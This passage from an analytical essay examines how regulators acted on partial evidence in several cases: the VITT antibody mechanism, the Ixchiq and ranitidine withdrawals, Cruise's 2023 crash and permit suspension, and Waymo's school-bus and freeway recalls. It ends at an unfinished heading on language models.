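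Later research has complicated the comparison with heparin. The antibodies in the heparin reaction recognise PF4 joined to heparin or a similar molecule. The VITT antibody binds to PF4 alone, at a site that largely overlaps with heparin's, so heparin can block the antibody in the laboratory, as *Anti-Platelet factor 4 immunothrombosis* explains. These findings do not show that heparin is safe for patients with VITT, but they suggest that the 2021 warning was a reasonable precaution based on a partial understanding of the mechanism.

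A laboratory test for the antibody, which *VITT Pathophysiology* describes as the characteristic marker of the disease, also changed diagnosis. Doctors can use it to link an individual case to the vaccine without comparing the number of cases with the number expected, which nobody could do for intussusception after RotaShield.

The test cannot by itself prove that a vaccine caused the condition, because natural adenovirus infections can also cause it. *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT* (Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-year-old boy who became ill about a week after a respiratory infection. Doctors first suspected a different platelet disorder and gave him a steroid. They found the antibody on his second day in the university hospital and clots in his pelvis and lungs on the fourth. They switched to immunoglobulin (antibodies from donors) and a blood thinner other than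 heparin. His platelet count recovered quickly, but the clots continued to spread until day 18, and he needed a second course of immunoglobulin. He had no symptoms a year later.

The mechanism made it easier to believe that the vaccine was the cause. Two adenovirus vaccines appeared to cause the same rare illness after a similar delay, and researchers could explain how one of them did so. A sceptic would have had to argue that the Johnson & Johnson cases resembled the AstraZeneca ones by coincidence.

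Officials still did not know how often the illness would occur. They had only six cases among 6.8 million doses, so the true rate could easily have been a third of the reported rate or twice as high. Some people had received the vaccine too recently to have fallen ill, and doctors who did not know about the condition may have missed cases. A more accurate estimate would require more time and better reporting.

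ACIP met on April 14 without reaching a decision and scheduled another meeting for April 23, according to the magazine POZ. After the second meeting, the agencies lifted the pause because they judged that the vaccine's benefit was greater than its risk. They added a warning about the clots, but the vaccine itself was unchanged.

### How the antibody arises

In 2025, researchers still did not know what first caused the immune system to make the antibody. It can appear four or five days after vaccination, too soon for a completely new immune response, so *Anti-Platelet factor 4 immunothrombosis* concluded that something must have prepared the immune system earlier. In *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026) identified the likely trigger as protein VII, which is attached to the DNA inside the adenovirus.

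In their account, a person first makes antibodies against protein VII, probably during an ordinary adenovirus infection. The vaccine then causes the immune cells that make these antibodies to multiply. These cells mutate as they divide, and a single mutation can replace a positively charged amino acid in the antibody with a negatively charged one. The altered antibody binds strongly to PF4, which is positively charged and resembles part of protein VII.

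Wang and colleagues found this mutation in the antibodies of all 21 patients they examined, 18 of whom had received AstraZeneca's vaccine and three Johnson & Johnson's. To test the mutation's effect, they compared a laboratory copy of one patient's antibody with a version in which the mutation was reversed. The copy caused clots in 13 of 15 mice, while the reversed version caused clots in only 3 of 12 and bound more strongly to protein VII. This is close to the kind of experiment Hill considered decisive, though it concerns only the last steps of the mechanism. Nobody has yet reproduced the whole sequence from vaccination to clot in an animal, and the researchers could not rule out further factors. A 2026 review, *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)*, more cautiously calls protein VII a "plausible" trigger.

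Of 100 patients, 99 had also inherited one of two variants of an antibody gene. Between 20% and 60% of people carry these variants, depending on their ancestry, so screening for them would help very little. If 60% of a population carries them and nearly all cases occur among carriers, a carrier's risk is only about 1.7 times the average. If 20% carry them, a carrier's risk is five times the average, which is still tiny when the average is one in a million. The mutation seems to be the rare step, and nobody can predict who will develop it.

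So even after five years of research, researchers cannot use the mechanism to predict individual cases or calculate a rate, but it may help them fix the vaccines. The part of protein VII that the antibodies recognise is only 15 amino acids long. Irsara and colleagues sequenced the virus that had infected the boy and found that its version differs slightly from those in the two vaccines. Comparing the versions could show vaccine designers which parts to change.

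### The 2025 suspension of Ixchiq

On August 22, 2025, the FDA suspended the US licence of Ixchiq, Valneva's vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain. Ixchiq contains a live, weakened form of the virus, so an obvious and likely mechanism of harm was that the vaccine itself caused the disease. In *Suspension of Biologics License under 21 CFR 601.6*, the memorandum explaining his decision, Prasad, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, counted 32 serious cases worldwide after about 51,000 doses, including 21 hospitalizations and three deaths. Twenty-six of the cases resembled chikungunya, and tests found the vaccine strain in five patients, one of whom died. The vaccine almost certainly caused these five cases, and showing this didn't require an estimate of how many cases to expect without vaccination. But the FDA had known of 28 of the 32 cases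 on August 6, when it lifted a pause for people aged 60 and over and approved stronger warnings instead. In its letter to Valneva, the FDA (2025) cited the earlier evidence and the four new reports, especially that of a 55-year-old man with possible meningitis or encephalopathy. Nobody reported testing him for the vaccine strain.

Prasad's comparison of benefit and risk is easier to dispute than the mechanism. For travellers aged 12 to 64 who spend six months in an outbreak area, he cited an estimate that 100,000 doses would prevent 41 hospitalizations and cause 485 serious adverse events. Reports of such events in people under 65 came to about 21 per 100,000 doses. For older travellers, the estimate was 220 hospitalizations prevented and 250 serious adverse events caused, compared with about 136 events reported. At the reported rates, the balance would favour the vaccine in both age groups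 for a six-month stay, but not for a stay of four weeks or less. Under-reporting could justify the higher adverse-event figures, and the estimate generously assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective, which no trial had directly shown. News.at's *Valneva* reports that the EU had lifted its age restriction in July 2025 because it judged that the benefit was greater than the risk. British regulators revoked the vaccine's authorisation in October 2026 after reviewing existing safety data again, according to Asianet Newsable's *VALN Stock Plunges 7% After-Hours As UK Revokes Valneva’s IXCHIQ Authorization*.

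## Ranitidine: withdrawn for a contaminant before any excess of cancers was seen

In April 2020 the FDA asked companies to withdraw every product containing the heartburn drug ranitidine, best known as Zantac, because the drug could break down into a chemical that causes cancer in animals. Nobody had shown that people who took ranitidine got cancer more often. RotaShield, by contrast, was suspended after infants became sick, when officials had no explanation for the illness.

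### How the drug can turn into a carcinogen

The chemical is N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which also occurs in cured meat, beer, tobacco smoke and some drinking water. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes it as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on good evidence from animals but without studies of people.

NDMA can form when dimethylamine reacts with nitrite. A ranitidine molecule has a dimethylamine group at one end and, at the other, a group of nitrogen and oxygen atoms that may be able to take the place of nitrite, so the drug may contain both ingredients. NDMA from ranitidine can keep forming while the tablets are on the shelf, whereas an impurity left over from manufacturing should stay at about the same level.

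Heat speeds up the formation of NDMA. The FDA (2020) described its tests in a letter to Emery Pharma, a laboratory that had petitioned for a recall. Every product had elevated NDMA after two weeks of accelerated ageing, which included storage at 40°C and 75% humidity. In one batch, NDMA also rose over five months at room temperature. The increase seemed to depend on the formulation and on how close the batch was to its expiry date. The FDA was still looking for the root cause and did not know exactly why some products were more stable than others.

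### From one laboratory's petition to a market withdrawal

Valisure, an online pharmacy in Connecticut that tests every batch it sells, raised the alarm in a petition dated September 9, 2019. The petition reported 2.4 to 3.3 million nanograms (ng) of NDMA per tablet, compared with the FDA's limit of 96 ng a day (Valisure, 2019).

These figures came from an FDA protocol that heats the sample to 130°C for 15 minutes. Valisure acknowledged in the petition that it suspected the heat was producing much of the NDMA. When it repeated the test at body temperature, it detected no NDMA in the tablets, or in tablets dissolved in simulated stomach or intestinal fluid. It found some only after adding a lot of nitrite to the stomach fluid. But this test could not detect less than 100 ng, so a tablet slightly over the daily limit would have passed.

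The FDA soon found that some test methods created NDMA, the impurity they were meant to measure, and that a protocol it had published for blood pressure drugs was unsuitable for ranitidine. Using other methods, it tested about 180 samples and found 0.013 to 2.97 parts per million, or about 4 to 890 nanograms of NDMA a day for someone taking 300 milligrams of ranitidine. Of these samples, 46 exceeded the limit, and the highest was nine times the limit. Valisure's lowest result from heated samples was over 5,000 times the FDA's highest, per tablet. Janet Woodcock, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said in autumn 2019 that many of the levels were "much lower" than outside scientists had first claimed, HBW Insight reported.

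The FDA first tried to remove only the bad batches. In the autumn it asked companies to recall any that exceeded the limit, and in December it asked them to test every batch before release. These measures were not enough because the level of the impurity could rise after testing. A batch that passed in December could fail by the following summer, especially if it had spent a week in a hot delivery van.

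On April 1, 2020, the FDA asked companies to withdraw all ranitidine, including batches that had passed testing, because it was "no longer confident that any ranitidine product will remain stable" until its expiry date. Woodcock said that many samples had been acceptable but that the agency did not know how, or for how long, people might have stored the product. The FDA made this a request because it generally has no power to order a drug recall, but the request worked like a suspension, since a company could return to the market by proving that its product stayed stable. The same month, the European Medicines Agency's committee recommended suspending ranitidine across the EU, where the legal test is whether a medicine's benefit still outweighs its risk.

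### Where the limit of 96 nanograms comes from

The FDA calculated the limit with a method from ICH M7, an international guideline on drug impurities that can damage DNA. The calculation starts with the TD50, the daily dose that would give tumours to half of a group of animals over a lifetime. The usual TD50 for NDMA in rats is 0.096 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

The method then assumes that risk falls in a straight line with dose. A dose 50,000 times smaller than the TD50 would therefore cause cancer in 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 2, and the guideline accepts this level of risk. For a person weighing 50 kilograms, the calculation is

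0.096 mg/kg × 50 kg ÷ 50,000 = 0.000096 mg, or 96 ng a day.

Someone who took 96 ng of the contaminant every day for 70 years would have an estimated 1 in 100,000 extra chance of cancer. No study has measured this risk. The body repairs some DNA damage, so small doses may be less harmful than a straight-line extrapolation from rats suggests, though people could also be more sensitive than rats. The method is deliberately cautious, which makes it better for setting a limit than for predicting how many people will get cancer.

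If we use it for prediction anyway, the worst sample the FDA tested implies a lifetime cancer risk of about 9 in 100,000. If the risk is proportional to the total dose, taking tablets like that daily for five years gives a risk of about 1 in 150,000.

### Why nobody could have counted the cancers in time

The estimate above implies about seven extra cancers over the lifetimes of a million people who took the worst tablets for those five years. In the largest later study, users of similar drugs, whose average age was about 59, developed cancer at 15.65 per 1,000 people a year. At that rate, a million people would have about 78,000 cancers in five years even without NDMA, and chance would typically move the total by about 280 in either direction. The excess would stand out clearly only if the estimate were about 80 times too low.

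Even that assumes the extra cancers appear within the five years, but many cancers take decades to develop. It also assumes that ranitidine users are otherwise like the comparison group, but heartburn and ulcers can be linked to cancer, and smoking and diet differ between groups. A 1% error in the expected count would be about 780 cases, over a hundred times the predicted effect. The X-car skids posed the same problem on a much smaller scale.

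Spontaneous reports were unlikely to help either. Valisure pointed out that the NDMA was not enough to make anyone acutely ill, so patients had no reason to connect the drug with a tumour years later. *Pharmacoepidemiological Research on N-Nitrosodimethylamine-Contaminated Ranitidine Use and Long-Term Cancer Risk*, a Taiwanese cohort study, notes that the FDA's database contains disproportionately many reports of several cancers among ranitidine users. But publicity and lawsuits could easily produce such a pattern.

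Regulators would probably never have seen a statistical signal, so in practice they had to decide whether to act on the chemistry.

### Testing whether the body makes NDMA

Valisure's most frightening claim was that ranitidine turns into NDMA inside the body. The main evidence was a 2016 study by Zeng and Mitch at Stanford, in which the NDMA volunteers excreted in their urine over 24 hours rose from 110 to 47,600 ng after they took ranitidine.

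In June 2020 the FDA ran a more careful trial with 18 healthy volunteers. Each was to receive 300 milligrams of ranitidine and a placebo in random order, first on a diet without cured meat and then on one with plenty of it, which supplies nitrite. Neither the volunteers nor the staff knew which pill was which. On both diets, the median amount of NDMA in a day's urine was lower after ranitidine than after the placebo (0.6 versus 10.5 ng without cured meat, and 11.9 versus 23.4 ng with it), but neither difference was statistically significant.

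Zeng and Mitch later retracted their study because their analytical method had produced a false result. In an interview on *Ranitidine*, the FDA researchers said the retraction came after they had finished their trial and submitted it for publication. The error seems to have resembled the one in Valisure's heated test, as both teams used gas chromatography on samples that still contained ranitidine.

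The trial rules out a result close to Stanford's, but it could have missed a much smaller effect. According to earlier research that Valisure quoted, people excrete only about 0.05% of NDMA in urine. The body would therefore have to make roughly 20,000 ng to add 10 ng to the urine, and an extra 96 ng would be undetectable there. The FDA scientists' own summary, *New science, drug regulation, and emergent public health issues*, reports that NDMA did not increase in the volunteers' blood either.

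In *In Vitro Analysis of N-Nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA) Formation From Ranitidine Under Simulated Gastrointestinal Conditions*, Gao, Karfunkle and colleagues (2021) put ranitidine tablets in artificial stomach fluid for two hours. With nitrite at 100 micromoles per litre, the top of the normal range, they found only the 20 or so ng of NDMA that the tablets had contained at the start. In the smaller of the two fluid volumes they tested, 50 times as much nitrite produced no additional NDMA. In Valisure's tests, NDMA had first appeared at a nitrite concentration of 25,000 micromoles per litre, 250 times the top of the normal range.

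### Comparing ranitidine users with users of similar drugs

The largest study of cancer in patients who took ranitidine is *Ranitidine Use and Incident Cancer in a Multinational Cohort*, by You, Seo and colleagues (2023). They identified 1.18 million people in 11 databases who had started ranitidine or another H2 blocker, the class of acid-reducing drugs that includes ranitidine. Comparing ranitidine users with people taking another drug for the same complaint avoids much of the bias of comparing patients with healthy people. The main analysis used 217,406 matched pairs from the four databases that passed the study's quality checks.

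Ranitidine users developed cancer at 1.04 times the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.12. The ratio was higher in the Spanish data (1.16) and the Korean data (1.11). Both results were statistically significant until the researchers adjusted for bias, which they measured using illnesses that neither drug should cause. The difference in risk did not grow with total dose. Two smaller studies had also found no increase in overall cancer risk, one in South Korea that compared ranitidine with famotidine and one in the UK that compared it with omeprazole.

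These results are evidence against a large increase in cancer risk, but they can't show whether there is a small one. An interval reaching 1.12 is compatible with a 12% increase, and the FDA's method predicts an increase of about 0.01% even for the most contaminated tablets. Average follow-up in the four main databases was only 2.6 to 5.8 years, and prescription records don't include ranitidine bought over the counter.

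*The Association between Ranitidine Use and Gastrointestinal Cancers* also compared ranitidine with similar drugs, but concluded that the results supported the view that NDMA causes cancer in people. It criticised a Japanese study that found no such effect for its short follow-up and misclassified patients. Those criticisms are fair, but doubting a negative result because of its short follow-up doesn't show that ranitidine causes cancer. For a study of this kind to detect an increased risk, ranitidine would have to be far more dangerous than the animal data suggest.

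Valsartan, a blood pressure drug, was much more contaminated than ranitidine. The FDA estimated that taking contaminated valsartan daily for four years might cause one extra cancer per 8,000 people (cited in You et al.). Under the formula used to set the limit, that risk implies a dose of about 21,000 ng of the contaminant a day, over 20 times the amount in the worst ranitidine sample. A Danish study still found no association between contaminated valsartan and cancer.

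### The cancer claims in court

People with cancer sued the makers of Zantac, and the courts had to decide whether the plaintiffs' expert witnesses had a sound enough basis to testify. In the federal cases, Judge Rosenberg excluded them and gave summary judgment to the companies (Brothers and Harmon, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*).

Delaware's Superior Court, by contrast, admitted similar opinions on May 31, 2024, under a rule that it read as favouring admission. The companies appealed. According to Marshall Dennehey's *Delaware Supreme Court's Reversal of Trial Court Decision on Zantac Expert Testimony*, they argued that the judge had wrongly focused on whether NDMA causes cancer rather than whether ranitidine does, and that the experts should have had to identify the dose at which the cancers begin. Both arguments expose the weak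 part of the plaintiffs' case, because a large enough dose of NDMA may well cause cancer even if a few hundred nanograms never caused anyone's tumour.

On July 10, 2025, Delaware's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision and sent the cases back, holding that the judge should not have started from a presumption in favour of letting the experts testify (Mealey's, *Delaware Supreme Court Says Expert Testimony Improperly Admitted In Zantac Case*, 2025). The court ruled on what evidence a jury may hear and did not find that ranitidine is harmless. The ruling also does not imply that the FDA was wrong to act, since a regulator can act on a risk that no individual patient could prove in court.

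### Back on sale in 2025

On November 24, 2025, the FDA (2025) approved reformulated ranitidine tablets. Only VKT Pharma makes them, and they require a prescription, according to The Medical Letter (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA clears reformulated ranitidine after 5-year recall* reports that patients must keep the tablets in the original bottle with a drying agent and use them within 90 days of opening it.

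Knowing even part of the mechanism was extremely useful here, because it let the FDA set a condition that a laboratory could check. NDMA had to stay low throughout the shelf life, including after a patient opened the bottle. The company did not have to show that its tablets cause no cancer, which would have been as hopeless as showing that the old ones did.

The new restrictions resemble some that Emery Pharma proposed in January 2020, including prescription-only sale and protection from heat. The FDA rejected those proposals because it was removing the drug altogether. It could perhaps have let the more stable products stay on sale under such rules, but in April 2020 it did not yet have the stability data to identify those products.

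### A sound precaution or an unproven harm

The main argument for the withdrawal is that patients could easily switch to other drugs. FDA tests found no NDMA in famotidine, cimetidine, omeprazole or two other common acid reducers. When ranitidine came back, an American Gastroenterological Association headline called it "unlikely to provide greater clinical benefit", which suggests that most patients had lost little without it. In the earlier formula, p × H was small, but C was probably even smaller.

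If withdrawing ranitidine prevented at most about seven cancers per million users over five years of treatment, a handful of serious ulcers among people who stopped treatment would have cancelled the benefit. The FDA tried to limit this risk by telling prescription patients to speak to a doctor before stopping. The danger from the contaminant may also have been greater than the FDA's samples showed, because the agency could not test tablets that had been kept for a year in a hot bathroom. For a drug with no good substitute, the same chemistry would have been a poor reason for a complete withdrawal.

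Valisure is more open than the FDA to the charge of mistaking a plausible mechanism for a proven harm. It called ranitidine a likely human carcinogen, based largely on the heated tests and the Stanford study. Announcing the petition, Valisure (2019) quoted its chief executive, David Light, as saying, "There's no acceptable cancer risk for a drug like this." Taken literally, that would rule out any limit above zero, although people consume small amounts of NDMA in ordinary food and water.

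The FDA considered whether the body makes NDMA from ranitidine, and in December 2019 it reported some evidence that this happens when nitrite is present. But it based the April withdrawal on the measured increase in NDMA during storage and the uncertainty about how people kept their tablets. The retraction of the Stanford study did not affect those reasons, so the decision still looks sound even though the most alarming part of the original warning was wrong.

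## Driverless cars: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo from 2025

Laboratories could measure the contaminant in ranitidine before anyone had counted extra cancers. A driverless car is harder to test in advance because the danger depends partly on what other people do on the road. But the car records what its sensors detected and how its software responded, so investigators can often reconstruct a failure to within a hundredth of a second. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can already suspend a company's permits immediately, and NHTSA oversees recalls of the software.

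In a driverless car, perception software uses cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to identify and locate objects. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go, and planning software chooses the car's path and speed. Neural networks, whose behaviour comes from learned weights, usually do much of the perception and prediction. Engineers combine them with written rules, such as what the car should do after a collision. An engineer can find and change a rule that produces the wrong action. When a network misjudges a scene, the engineer can see the mistake in the logs but often can't explain it, and may have to retrain the network and measure whether the mistake becomes rarer.

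### The collision of October 2, 2023

Cruise, a San Francisco company about 79% owned by GM, began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. After its worst accident, it gave California's utilities regulator two reports (Cruise, 2024). One was a review of the company's dealings with officials by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the other was an analysis of the car's data by Exponent, which had also helped investigate the Galaxy Note 7.

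On the evening of October 2, a woman crossed 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal and paused in the left lane. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. She landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her, the last moment when braking could have prevented the impact. The car began braking half a second later and hit her at 18.6 miles per hour. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

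The car's next actions are much harder to excuse. It ran over the woman, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour, dragging her underneath. Exponent observed that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

### How the software misread the impact

After a collision, Cruise's software used the object's last tracked position to work out where the car had been hit. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane, out of traffic, after a side impact. The woman was lying face down, and the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software got her position wrong and classified the impact as a side collision.

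Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software did not track her again.

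Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was the car's classification of the collision as a side impact, and that the map error contributed. Correcting either would probably have prevented the dragging, as would a rule against moving after hitting anything that might be a person. The car had stopped recognising the woman as human, but this made no difference because its software responded to a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if it had hit a pedestrian. Most of the failure was in parts that engineers could read and change. The exception was the car losing track of her, which has a fairly ordinary explanation, since most of her body was hidden from the sensors.

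### The suspension

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day and showed them a video. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the second movement from another agency and received the full video on October 13.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had played, or tried to play, the full video, but that a poor internet connection may have disrupted the crucial part. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, had been told about the dragging before the meeting, but nobody pointed it out. The lawyers did not find that anyone had meant to mislead the DMV. They did not interview any regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law scholar, noted that their clients included both Cruise and GM.

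On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing. It said it suspended the service permit because the cars were not safe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It considered the cars unsafe because the pull-over showed that they "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a collision involved a pedestrian. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two similar grounds for suspending the testing permit and says that there is "no set time for a suspension". Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

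To get its permits back, Cruise had to provide a root cause analysis, show that it had tested its changes, and explain why it had not shared the complete footage at first. The DMV had suspended the permits without a full explanation of the failure, but it required one before reinstating them.

### Whether the crash, its cause or lost trust decided it

The decision can't have been based on statistics. Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in over five million miles. With a single injury, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one per 200 million miles to one per 900,000 miles, which includes both very safe and rather dangerous drivers.

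The cause was only partly known. On October 16 Cruise had told the DMV that its cars pull over when they detect a collision. The DMV does not seem to have known that the software had classified this collision as a side impact, which Cruise described in its recall report in early November.

But the type of failure was strong evidence by itself. A sound driving system should never drive off with a person under the car, so the expected number of such events is close to zero, as it was for GM's broken wheels. The DMV could reasonably have halted the cars after one, without knowing anything about lidar or maps.

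The timing suggests that lost trust mattered more than the manoeuvre itself. The DMV had the full video on October 13 and an outline of the explanation three days later, yet the cars kept carrying passengers until October 24. If the manoeuvre had alarmed officials enough to order a halt, they would presumably have done so sooner. At the October 16 meeting, officials accused Cruise of misleading them. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension "a direct result of a proverbial self-inflicted wound" by Cruise's leaders and staff. However, the firm was hired to examine disclosure, not vehicle safety, so it was likely to find the cause in disclosure. Koopman (2024), who studied both reports, said much of the lawyers' report was about "who knew what, and who said what to whom, when".

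Trust also affects the safety judgment. The DMV depended on Cruise for the video, the logs and the explanation. If Cruise had left out the worst part of one accident, the 20-foot drag, officials had reason to wonder about other accidents and to doubt any interim measure the company offered. The crash alone could probably have justified a suspension, but if Cruise had not withheld information, the DMV might well have accepted a quick software update.

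Cruise paused all its driverless cars in late October and recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car still on October 2. Because the failure mechanism was known, this was a specific claim that engineers could check against the recorded data.

Cruise's recall repaired the fault it had traced in how its cars behaved after a collision, but this addressed only part of what federal investigators had asked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) explains that the agency had opened its investigation to find out whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars getting too close to people in crosswalks. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports, of which Cruise had identified 1,113 as conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved collisions and three involved injuries, and in all five collisions the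 car had tried to avoid the person. The three injuries are hard to reconcile with Cruise's claim of only one, though the figures may cover different periods or include cars with safety drivers. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations. It never said whether the cars had been careful enough around pedestrians.

### Waymo and the school buses

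In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, after a media report that one of its cars had failed to stay stopped for a school bus (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). US drivers generally must stop while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

Texas officials had recorded at least 19 illegal passes of school buses in Austin when Waymo announced a recall in December, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Cameras on the buses recorded the violations. The school district's lawyer said that in one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it passed the bus. Nobody was hit in any of the incidents.

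Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, identifies the cause of the fault fairly precisely. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo dated the first known case to September 22 and linked the fault to 12 citations for incidents between September 25 and November 14.

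Engineers found the fault in October while studying an increase in such events. Waymo updated all the cars between November 5 and 17 so that staying still for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Like the steel enclosure around the 787's battery, the update was meant to make the original error harmless, and it did not require anyone to explain the wrong predictions.

### What a count after the repair can test

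Anyone with the bus recordings could check Waymo's diagnosis. If the August release had caused the violations and the update had removed the cause, the recordings should have shown almost none after November 17.

The early evidence was ambiguous. In a letter of November 20, the Austin school district reported five incidents that month after software updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). But Waymo did not finish installing the update until November 17, so some of those cars may not have had it. By late January there had been at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

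Suppose there were 20 violations before the update and four after it, and the first period had twice as many school days. At an unchanged rate, the district would have recorded about ten violations in the second period. If the rate had not changed, the chance of so few after the update would be about 6%. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) quotes Waymo's claim that the update "meaningfully improved" the cars. These figures support that claim, since the update probably helped, but it evidently did not solve the whole problem.

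A violation after a repair can mean that the repair failed or that there was a second cause. Investigators have to examine individual cases to find out which, because they can't tell from a count. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the NTSB's findings on a January 12 incident in Austin. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The software fix could not have prevented this, because a person made the mistake.

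There were also signs of other causes before the repair. An "increased" rate implies that some cars had passed buses before the August release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, although it is unclear how many occurred before September.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the repair had worked. The review covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025. It also reports that the total number of incidents is not public.

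This comparison may look worse than it is because the two periods differ greatly in length. Waymo's first known case came only eight weeks before the update was finished, and about 35 school weeks followed before the review opened. If NHTSA's earlier incidents all fell within those eight weeks, the later ones could outnumber them even if the weekly rate had fallen by three-quarters. Waymo also says it has received no citations since March. If there were no incidents after March either, the later ones happened within about 15 school weeks, and the rate fell by less than half. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is closer without the incident dates and the number of bus encounters. In either case, the August release cannot have been the only cause unless the repair was faulty.

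### Why the cars kept running

A recall of driving software can come after the repair and need not interrupt service. Waymo filed the school bus recall more than three weeks after updating the last car. Waymo's earlier *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, filed in May 2025, concerned collisions with gates and chains and covered software older than a November 2024 release.

The Austin school district wanted more than a recall and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads around schools during pickup and drop-off until the company could ensure that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and NHTSA did not order a halt.

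Waymo's main defence is that its cars are safer than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that they have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures as 80% fewer crashes with injuries, 91% fewer with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. (Twelve times fewer is the same as 92% fewer.)

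If these figures are roughly right, suspending the whole service could cause more injuries than it prevents, because many passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But the company produced the figures itself, and they depend on which human drivers, roads and crashes it chose for comparison. They also average over all driving, so cars that are excellent at avoiding crashes overall could still have a fault near school buses that would not affect the crash statistics until a car hit a child.

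Peña also said that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers around school buses. He noted that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year, and five other vehicles passed the same bus on January 12. Waymo had two dozen violations in about half a school year, or about 48 a year at that pace. Its rate would equal the human rate if its cars made up about one in 200 of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus in Austin. The district says human violations have fallen, so that share would now have to be higher. Waymo mentioned thousands of bus encounters a week nationwide but gave no figure for Austin, so its claim can't be checked.

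A similar problem arose in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This compares how quickly each would brake, but not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 miles per hour past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA said it would examine how the car was meant to behave there.

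The safety comparison is therefore a reasonable argument against suspending Waymo altogether, but a weak one against the district's request. Staying away from schools for a few hours on school days would have given up little of the claimed benefit, and Waymo could have returned once the count stayed at zero.

### Freeway closures and floods in 2026

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

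On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. This time Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the "root causes". It concluded that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The April measures had evidently not covered all of these problems, much as Samsung's first diagnosis had not covered the replacement batteries. Waymo began updating the software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and finished the update on June 29. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

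The cars run nearly the same software, so one unusual arrangement of cones can cause the same failure in all of them. Seven failures in one day are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence about how often the fault occurs, and the usual formula for rare, independent events would make the result look far less likely than it was. For the same reason, a fault can appear in many cars on the first day they encounter the wrong conditions, and a long period without failures may only mean that they have not encountered them.

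Waymo acted on even less evidence after April 20, when an empty car detected floodwater on a 40-mile-per-hour road and slowed but did not stop. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company responded that day by restricting driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. One event was enough because the restriction was narrow and the danger was obvious. Waymo was still developing the final repair when it filed the recall on May 6.

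## Language models withdrawn or suspended: GPT-4o, Grok and Claude Fable 5

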